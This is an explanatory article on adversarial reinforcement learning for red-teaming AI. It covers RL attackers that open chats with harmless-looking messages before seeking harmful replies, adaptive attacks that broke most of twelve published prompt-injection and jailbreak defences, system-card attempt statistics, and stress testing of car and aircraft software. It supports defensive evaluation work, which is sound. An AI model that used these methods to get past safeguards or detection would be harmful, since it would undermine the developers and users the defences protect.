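# Adversarial reinforcement learning against AI systems that change over time

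## What does it mean to attack an AI system over time?

Adversarial reinforcement learning looks for failures in an AI system by training a second program, the attacker, to cause them. The system under attack is the target, which papers also call the victim, the defender or the system under test. It may be a chat model, a robot in a simulated game or the software that drives a car. The attacker makes a move, observes what the target does, and chooses its next move accordingly. Researchers and companies often run such attacks on behalf of a system's owner, to find failures before someone else does. They call this red teaming. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, a failure usually means text that the developer trained the model not to produce, such as instructions for building a bomb. For a driving system, it may mean a collision.

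Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. Without being shown the right action, the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards those that bring the highest total reward over time. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth taking if it leads to a situation in which later actions earn a lot. An attacker trained with RL can therefore learn to start with a few messages that look harmless.

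### The terms, and what they stand for in an attack

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the attacker is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), a single number. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′. The Markov assumption is that rewards and transitions depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still affects the future.

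A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Training an attacker means searching for a good policy, usually measured by its discounted sum of rewards. In this sum, a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, the attacker counts only the next reward, and if γ = 1, it counts a success on the tenth turn as much as one on the first. The horizon is the number of future steps over which the attacker counts reward.

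The value of a state, V(s), is the total that the attacker can expect from that state onwards. Under the best policy it obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The expression in square brackets is the value of one action in that state.

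Two published set-ups show how these terms apply to an attack. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) trains an attacker to hold a conversation with a language model. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) searches for ways a simulated car can hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

| Term | Chat attack of Belaire and colleagues | Driving test of Koren and Kochenderfer |
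|---|---|---|
| State | The whole conversation so far | The situation in the simulator, which the attacker knows only through the starting conditions and its own past actions |
| Action | The next message | The pedestrian's acceleration, and errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity |
| Transition | The target's reply, which joins the conversation | The car's reaction and one time step of simulated motion |
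| Reward | A classifier's harm score for the reply, minus its score for the attacker's own message | Zero for a collision, a large penalty for a run that ends without one, and a smaller penalty at each step for unlikely actions |
| Policy | The rule that produces the next message | The rule that produces the next disturbance |

The subtraction in the chat attack favours mild messages that draw harmful replies. Belaire and colleagues note that this also makes the attack harder for safeguards to detect. In another design, from *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), each action consists of a written chain of reasoning and a message, and the attacker has a maximum number of turns to reach its goal.

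An attacker could solve the Bellman equation if it knew every transition probability, but it almost never knows them all. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that even someone who knows the full rules of a game cannot write down the transitions the attacker faces, because these depend on how the target will act. The attacker in that paper could observe the target's actions without limit but had no access to its internal workings. Under such conditions the attacker has to learn from trials, and RL is a way to do that.

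### A two-turn example

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has two turns with a chat model. A direct attempt to get a harmful reply succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker can instead use a turn to send a preparatory message, which draws no harmful reply itself but has a 60% chance of creating a context in which the model is more likely to comply. If the preparation works, the next attempt has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the chance stays at 5%.

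Two independent direct attempts both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the attacker succeeds in 9.75% of conversations. If the attacker prepares first, the success rate is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 20%.

Solving the Bellman equation backwards from the last turn gives the second plan. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ = 1. On the last turn, the best action is a direct attempt because no later turn follows, so the state is worth 0.30 with trust and 0.05 without it. On the first turn, a direct attempt is worth 0.05 immediately plus a 95% chance of reaching a second turn worth 0.05, for a total of 0.0975. A preparatory message is worth nothing immediately, but it has a 60% chance of leading to a state worth 0.30 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth 0.05, for a total of 0.20. The preparatory message is therefore the better first action. It earns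 no reward itself, so all of its value comes from the states that follow.

A real attacker doesn't know these percentages at the start. One standard way to learn them is Q-learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes it among the basic methods of RL. The attacker keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every move, it shifts that estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. At first, preparation seems worthless because only direct attempts sometimes succeed, so an attacker that always chose the action with the highest estimate might never prepare at all. If it sometimes tries preparation anyway, it finds that attempts with trust succeed about three times in ten. The estimate for that state climbs towards 0.30, and later updates pass part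 of this value back to the preparatory message, whose estimate settles around 0.20.

Which plan is better depends on the discount factor. Below about 0.33, the loss from delaying the reward outweighs the benefit of building trust, and the direct attempt has the higher value under the same equation. How reward is assigned also matters. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) treats each turn as a separate training example and rewards it according to how far that turn's reply meets the attack's objective, whatever the final outcome. This makes it clear which message worked. In the invented example, though, the preparatory message would earn no reward, so the attacker would learn the weaker plan. (In practice, a preparatory reply may already contain part of what the attacker is after, and the message would then earn some reward.) Belaire and colleagues instead learn a value function over whole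 conversation histories, so that an early message can be credited for later results.

With a third turn, the attacker can gain by adapting to the replies. Suppose that trust survives a refusal and that the attacker can tell from the replies whether it has won trust. The best plan is to prepare first, then make two attempts if the preparation worked, or prepare again and make one attempt if it did not. This succeeds 38.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three direct attempts. If the attacker had to fix all three moves in advance, its best plan would be to prepare once and attempt twice, which succeeds 34.5% of the time. Reading the replies therefore adds about four percentage points. Control engineers call a plan that adapts to feedback closed-loop and one fixed in advance open-loop, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses the same terms for attacks on language models.

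### What can change during an attack

In the example only the conversation changes, which is the first and fastest of four kinds of change. A chat model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) will still reply differently to the same request after a different conversation. If the model is carrying out a task, its context also includes the web pages, files and results it has read. More context can also help the target. Belaire and colleagues give the target the full conversation at every turn, and argue that tests which omit it often inflate the attacker's success because the target lacks the context it needs to defend itself effectively.

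The target's weights may also change if it keeps learning from data while in use. An attacker who can tamper with some of that data can influence how the target changes. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) includes the learner's current model in the state and treats the altered training item as the action.

Defences can react while the weights stay the same. A filter may become stricter after a suspicious message, or a monitor may suspend an account after several refusals. The response to a given move then depends on what came before it. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) allows for this generally by letting the target's policy depend on the interaction's history rather than only on the present state.

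Lastly, the developer may patch the target or replace it with a new version. This usually includes a change of weights, but one that the developer chooses to make and that happens all at once. It also tends to happen between attacks, since a conversation may last minutes while a version may last weeks or months. An attacker whose horizon ends with the conversation therefore has no reason to plan for a patch.

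### Fixed targets and adapting targets

If the target's weights, defences and version stay the same while the attacker trains, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player game and hold the target's policy fixed. The target's choices then become part of the transition probabilities, like friction or gravity in the simulator, and only one player remains. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this formally for attacks on any fixed RL agent. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that in safety-critical work it is standard to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults.

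As Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain, a Markov decision process (MDP) requires transition probabilities and rewards to stay the same over time, a property called stationarity. A target that adapts violates this assumption. As the target learns, the best response to it changes, and the guarantees for a single learner no longer apply. If the target does not learn, single-learner methods are enough, even when it acts partly at random.

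In the two-turn example, suppose that the developer patches the invented model so that trust no longer helps, and an attempt succeeds 5% of the time with or without it. The attacker that learned to prepare first now succeeds in only 5% of conversations, about half of what it would get from two direct attempts. Preparing first stops being the better plan once the success rate after trust falls below about 13%. If the attacker's state contains only the conversation, nothing in it accounts for the drop, and the same message in the same state works less often than before. Some learning methods treat such a shift as random fluctuation, while others model the opponent to predict what it will do.

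Including whatever governs the adaptation in the state restores the MDP. For example, a monitor might suspend an account after three refusals. An attacker that tracks only the current conversation will lose access at unpredictable moments. If it also tracks the account's total refusals across all conversations, the transition probabilities are stable again. It can then learn that a risky attempt can bring the account closer to suspension, and that opening a new conversation does not reset the count.

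*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to an opponent that learns. It builds a "meta-game" on top of the original game. Each step of the meta-game is a whole round of the original, the state holds the policy parameters of all players, and the action is the policy that the learner will use in the next round. The opponent updates its policy between rounds, and this update is part of the meta-game's transition. The experiments cover simple games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, not the security of deployed systems, but the learner gained a lot by planning across the opponent's updates. It discovered a known extortion strategy against opponents that treated it as a fixed part of their environment.

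Such a meta-game is an ordinary MDP only if the learner can see the opponent's parameters and the opponent's next update depends only on the current state. Both conditions held in the small games of Lu and colleagues. For a larger game, they replaced the parameters with a record of past play, because using whole policies as inputs and outputs does not scale. When the parameters are hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the learner sees only signs of the true state and has to choose its actions based on its past observations. Anyone attacking a commercial language model faces both problems, since the model has billions of weights and the developer usually keeps them secret. The attacker has to infer from the model's replies how it has changed.

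A new version is the hardest kind of change to represent in a state. A learning rule or a suspension rule can in principle supply transition probabilities, but a patch depends on what the developer has noticed and decided to fix, and an attacker will rarely have a usable model of that. It is simpler to treat each version as a new fixed target and train the attacker again. Gleave and colleagues did this on a small scale. In one of their games, a simulated runner tries to get past a blocker. The attacker they trained to play the blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of rounds by lying in positions that disrupted the runner's policy, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. Further training against this attacker protected the runner from it. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new attacker that won by physically getting in the way. They took the change of method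 as a hint that repeated retraining might protect against a range of attackers, but testing the retrained runner against only the first attacker would have missed its remaining weakness.

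## What does a test at a single moment leave out?

A static evaluation tests one version of the target with a fixed set of inputs. Testing Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner against only the old attacker would have been an example. For a language model, the inputs are often published attacks that worked on an earlier model.

A static evaluation uses fixed inputs, so the result of one attack doesn't influence the next. It allows few attempts, often one per input, while an attacker with a script can make thousands. It also covers only one version of the target and its defences, which the developer may replace a month later.

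### What a low score means

Suppose a model resists 99 of 100 known attacks. A stronger attacker could try the same 100 and then others, so it would do at least as well. Security depends on the success rate of the best attack available, but a static evaluation tests only a small part of the available attacks. The highest success rate it measures is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, and it sets no upper bound.

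More attempts of the same kind do not change this. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 0.05% of the time, but this limit does not apply to other kinds of attempts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, discussed a case with 6,000 failures. He still advised against using an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email) wherever a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

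### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

Stronger attackers can succeed far more often than the attacks in a static test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

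The defences are of four types:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, so that the model does not lose sight of it.
- Training defences train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious inputs or outputs.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from the untrusted material.

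Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Each repeats a loop of proposing candidate attacks, scoring them, selecting the promising ones, and updating the method for proposing more. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which wording changes would bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. In the RL attack, a language model writes the candidates and training adjusts its weights according to their scores. The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model rewrite some of them. In the fourth family, people carry out the loop themselves.

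The RL attacker worked in sessions of five attempts at one goal. After each attempt it saw the target's reply and a score, and the best of the five scores counted as the session's result. It had 32 sessions per goal, and its weights changed between sessions. It also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. Against Data Sentinel, a secret-knowledge defence, its first attempts were simple and all scored low. Midway through training a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined these into one that exploited details of how the defence worked.

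| Defence | Type | Attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | RL, gradient | 98% with RL, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | RL | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | RL | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96%, against 2% originally reported |
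| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | RL | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Each percentage for the search attack is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded. The scenarios come from AgentDojo, a public test bed in which an agent handles everyday tasks such as email and travel planning.

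The paper compares static and adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in the same scenarios. AgentDojo's standard attack text never succeeded, with or without any of seven defences, so a developer who looked only at the static score would have seen no difference between them. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence. These results also weaken the paper's conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness, since one such defence, Spotlighting, reduced the search attack's success from 75% to 47%. However, the search varies a lot from run to run, so the difference may be partly luck.

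Nasr and colleagues tested human attacks in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack had also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

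The paper does not rank the defences, and its percentages are not comparable across them, because Nasr and colleagues chose for each defence the attack they expected to work best and mostly followed the test procedure of each original paper. They also allowed generous computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how efficiently. They gave the attacker the detector's confidence score when testing filters, which an outsider might not see. They left out "plan-then-execute" designs, in which the agent settles its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. The paper's results therefore do not extend to these designs, which suit only a limited set of tasks.

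Later work suggests that adaptive attackers do not always come close to 90%. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small agents that researchers hardened with a system called PIPETTE. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 scenarios. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked there on an unprotected model, so part of the difference between the two rates comes from the choice of scenarios.

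### Repeating an attack and learning from failure

An attacker with many attempts has an advantage even if it learns nothing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 63%, and 69 attempts are enough for an even chance.

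Learning from failures raises these odds. In the simplest case, the attacker just avoids repeating itself. Suppose that exactly one attack on a list of 100 works, and that it works every time. Picking from the list at random, with repeats, finds it within 100 attempts 63% of the time, while trying each attack once is certain to find it. An attacker that can tell how close it came does better still. If the first attempt has a 1% chance and every failure adds one percentage point to the next attempt's chance, the attacker passes 63% on the 14th attempt. After 20 attempts it has succeeded with probability 90%, compared with 18% for plain repetition. (Both calculations assume that the defence does not react to failed attempts, for instance by suspending the account.)

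To learn in this way, the attacker needs more feedback than whether an attempt succeeded. Nasr and colleagues point out that if every failure scores zero, the attacker cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the search becomes essentially random. They therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and comment on it. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, it took a median of 58 attempts. Across all the models and defences, progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts.

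The formula also assumes that every scenario is equally hard. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, so that a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average. The formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but here ten attempts can succeed only in the weak scenario, which is 10% of cases. Because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is a concave function of p, its average over unequal scenarios is never higher than its value at the average p. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker that only repeats itself. A result above that limit means that later attempts were better chosen than the first, while a lower result is expected from repetition but does not rule out some learning.

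### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, built with the security firm Gray Swan and others. The benchmark builds on a public competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them (Dziemian, 2026). The trade publication VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older ones for comparison. The last column below applies the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

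| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
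| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

Every result is lower than the formula predicts, as expected if some scenarios are much weaker than others. A single-attempt rate still understates the risk, since the rate over 15 attempts is about six times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol and ten times as high for Opus 5. The 2026 benchmark relaxes the limit on attempts but keeps its attacks fixed, so its figures are still lower bounds.

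Anthropic also tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, RL and human insights. The attacker has 200 attempts per scenario, and Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. These shares can differ widely. When Opus 5 used extended thinking (written reasoning before the model acts) and had no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use. The coding successes were spread across 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one scenario out of 14. This suggests many small weaknesses in coding but a single one in computer use, which a developer could look for and fix.

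Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario and they risk detection with every attempt. However, the coding test is lenient towards the model in one respect, because its attacker practised on earlier models and then used its attacks on Opus 5. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have found more.

In a mid-2026 comparison of four developers, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic reported how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

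The cards also show how narrowly a score applies. With the same weights and no added safeguards, extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes similar variation in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, with few failures when an attack arrives directly in the chat and more when it arrives through tools or outside content.

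### Why fixed tests remain useful

Fixed tests take much less computation. One standard attack on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used takes 80 runs of the agent, while their search could take up to 64,000 for each combination of model and defence. A fixed test is also easy to repeat. When two versions of a system face the same inputs, any difference in their scores beyond random variation comes from the versions themselves. If a developer trains a new attacker for each version, a worse score may only mean that the attacker trained better this time.

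This makes fixed tests good at catching regressions, where a newer model is weaker than an older one. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less robust variant of the next generation. A company that moved from GPT-5.5 to Luna could learn about this drop in robustness without designing any attacks of its own.

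Outsiders can also use fixed tests to compare many developers' models. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on new releases for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. When the tracker launched, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported prompt-injection success rates ranging from 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The high figure is more conclusive than the low one, because a successful attack proves a weakness, while a rate of 2.3% does not show how Argon would fare against attacks written for it.

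A comparison is fair only if the attacks do not favour one of the models. Anthropic warns that its benchmark figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the rest, because the attacks came from a competition in which that model was a target. Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, and Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum. A saturated test can still reveal a sudden regression, but it cannot show which of two strong models is harder to attack.

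## How does stress testing search for a chain of events that ends in failure?

When a fixed test stops finding failures, a developer can train an attacker to search for them. Engineers who test aircraft and car software have a similar problem, because a mature system fails so rarely that thousands of random simulations may contain no accidents. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses RL to find the most likely sequence of events that makes the target fail.

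The method looks for likely failures because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the target's lane too late for any driving software to avoid a collision. A developer learns little from such a collision, and much more from one that follows a series of fairly ordinary events.

### The simulator and the reward

The method needs a simulator that contains the target and its surroundings. The attacker's actions are disturbances, such as a gust of wind or, in the crosswalk test, an error in the car's readings. A probability model, p(x | s), gives the likelihood of disturbance x in state s. Engineers can build it from expert knowledge or fit it to data.

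The attacker treats the simulator as a black box. It can reset a run, advance it by one step and check whether it has ended. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether the run has failed, and the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing.

When a simulator hides its internal state, the attacker chooses a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values, and the simulator uses it to generate a disturbance. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the attacker can return to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it. This sequence serves as the state in the MDP.

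The reward has three parts:

- a constant R, zero or more, if the run ends in failure
- −d, where d is the miss distance, if the run ends without failure
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end.

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely disturbances cost the attacker more. Because log a + log b = log(ab), the total reward of a run that fails is

R + log p(x₀ | s₀) + log p(x₁ | s₁) + … = R + log [ p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … ]

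The product in brackets is the likelihood of the whole path. R is the same for every failure and the logarithm is an increasing function, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm being convex, but it is concave. The discount factor has to be 1, since otherwise late disturbances would reduce the total reward less than early ones. The gap between R and −d also has to be large enough that an unlikely failure still earns more reward than a likely run without a failure.

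### Two ways to crash

In an invented example, a simulated run lasts three steps. At each step, the car's sensor has a mild error with probability 0.1 and a severe one with probability 0.0001, and otherwise works normally. A severe error on the first step causes a crash immediately. Mild errors cause a crash only if three occur in a row. R is 0, and a run without a crash receives a penalty of 100.

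| Path | Likelihood | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error on the first step | 0.0001 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Three mild errors | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| One mild error, then normal | 0.081 | −2.5 | −102.5 |
| Normal throughout | 0.729 | −0.3 | −100.3 |

The three mild errors are ten times as likely as the severe one and earn the highest reward. A search that tries one disturbance at a time would miss them and report the severe error as the only weakness, because a single mild error never causes a crash. If the penalty for a run without a crash were only 5, the normal run would total −5.3 and score higher than both crashes, so the attacker would learn not to disturb the car.

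The table also shows why the better path is hard to learn. A run with one mild error scores worse than a run with none, and a run with two scores worse still. The reward improves only when the third error causes the crash. Basing the penalty on miss distance helps if each mild error brings the car closer to a collision, because the penalty then shrinks before the attacker finds a complete failure.

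### How the attacker searches

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seeds it has tried. At each situation s in the tree, it picks the seed a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average total reward that followed the choice of seed a in situation s in earlier runs. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search picked a there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly it does so. When a run leaves the tree, the search adds the new situation to it, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

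The supply of seeds is practically endless, so the search also limits how many it tries in each situation. This lets it revisit promising seeds often enough to judge them. With the settings of the aircraft study described below, it would have tried about 25 different seeds after 100 visits to a situation.

Deep RL instead trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) used a network that kept a memory of its past actions and took as input the starting positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian. One network could then search a range of starting conditions, whereas the earlier version needed separate training for each.

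For problems without a useful miss distance, Koren and Kochenderfer adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on a video game with very rare rewards. It keeps a pool of situations it has reached, returns to one by replaying the actions that led there, and explores onwards. It is more likely to return to situations that look valuable and that it has seldom visited. Koren and Kochenderfer compared it with the other two methods on their simulated crosswalk, running each for 100 iterations.

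| Scenario | Reward for ending close to the car | Steps | Deep RL | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found the likeliest failure of the three | Found failures | Found failures |
| Medium | No | 50 | Found none | Found likelier failures than Go-Explore | Found failures |
| Hard | No | 100 | Found none | Found none | Found failures |

The medium and hard scenarios start from the same positions and last five seconds. The only difference is that the hard one divides this time into twice as many steps, which was enough to keep tree search from finding a failure within its budget.

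A fourth method, the backward algorithm, improves a failure that another method has found. It trains a network from a point near the end of the failing run, where few decisions remain, and then moves the starting point back in stages. The network can depart from the original run and find a more likely version of it. In this comparison the algorithm improved every failure, but it also used batches ten times as large, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

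Both crosswalk studies depart from the derivation above by replacing the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average relative to its usual spread. This can change which chain of events the search finds, because under a normal distribution the log-likelihood falls with the square of this distance, while the published reward subtracts the distance itself. One disturbance of 3 standard deviations lowers the reward by 3, while three disturbances of 1.2 lower it by 3.6 in total. An attacker maximizing this reward would therefore choose the single large disturbance, even though the three smaller ones together are about ten times as likely.

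### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects an impending collision between aircraft and tells the pilots how to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

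The attacker controlled how the simulated pilots flew, but the pilots always obeyed climb and descent instructions perfectly after five seconds, or three for follow-up instructions. For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions and the likelihood of each manoeuvre came from a statistical model of radar data from the whole US airspace.

The attacker found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 search iterations for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 for each. These are not accident rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the attacker then steered them towards it. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time, found no near-collisions. In encounters where the attacker found none, a failure may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

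The individual failures were useful to the developers. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so he started his climb from below the other aircraft. In several encounters with three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two. All three ended up with the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it. Other failures happened only when a pilot manoeuvred aggressively against an instruction before obeying it, which pilots rarely do.

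Stress testing can find many failures that come from only a few faults. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a predicted flight path. Adaptive stress testing produced failures in 4,394 of 5,000 runs, compared with 5 for random simulation and 24 for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best results so far. But many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and after finding a failure the attacker tended to repeat it with small variations.

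### Searching for what an update made worse

A new version may be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not. Lee and colleagues' differential form of the method searches for such cases directly. It runs the new and old systems in two parallel simulators with the same seeds. The attacker earns R if the new system fails and loses R if the old one does. It also earns more when the new system comes close to failure and the old one stays far from it. The log-likelihoods of both runs count toward the attacker's reward as before.

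This suits a system that receives regular updates, because a failure that both versions share earns a reward of R − R = 0. If a developer instead attacked only the new version and replayed the results on the old one, much of the effort could go into finding weaknesses that the old version already had.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 paths, from 10 different starting situations, on which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 paths from 22 starting situations. It is probably better to count starting situations, since paths with the same start may be variations of one failure. ACAS X did better by both counts, as it did in separate studies based on random simulation, but the counts don't measure how much safer it is.

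Some of the failures also showed a drawback of ACAS X's design. It warns later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A developer would have to weigh these rare cases against the benefit of fewer alerts on many flights. The comparison between the two systems is not perfectly controlled, because once they behave differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators. A developer would therefore need to check that the new system's own behaviour caused the failure.

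### When the simulator is wrong

An attacker can exploit a simulator's errors as easily as the target's faults, and it can't find failures that the simulator leaves out. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. The simulator in the aircraft study left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, so Lee and colleagues think sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts. The study also could not find failures that depend on sensor noise or on a pilot permanently ignoring an instruction, because its simulator included neither.

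Stress testing can search for failures in a simple simulator and then check them in a more detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the backward algorithm to adapt failures from the simple simulator to the detailed one. If the algorithm moved its starting point back five times in a row without reproducing a failure, they rejected the original failure as a product of the simple simulator.

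In four comparisons on the crosswalk, this approach needed between 5% and 44% of the detailed simulation steps that a direct search took. The largest reduction, from 135,000 steps to 6,330, came when the detailed simulator had a much more realistic perception system. These counts exclude the simple simulator's steps. In the comparison with the smallest reduction, including those steps brought the total slightly above that of the direct search, so the method helps only when detailed steps take much more computation than simple ones. The adapted failures were also more likely to occur than those the direct search found.

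The approach also found a failure in DriveSim, Nvidia's industrial driving simulator, after 4,060 steps and 10 hours. The target was still a simple formula for following and braking, not a commercial driving system. A search that begins in the simple simulator may also miss failures that exist only in the detailed one, and a failure that occurs in both simulators might not happen on a road.

### Likely failures, severe failures and total risk

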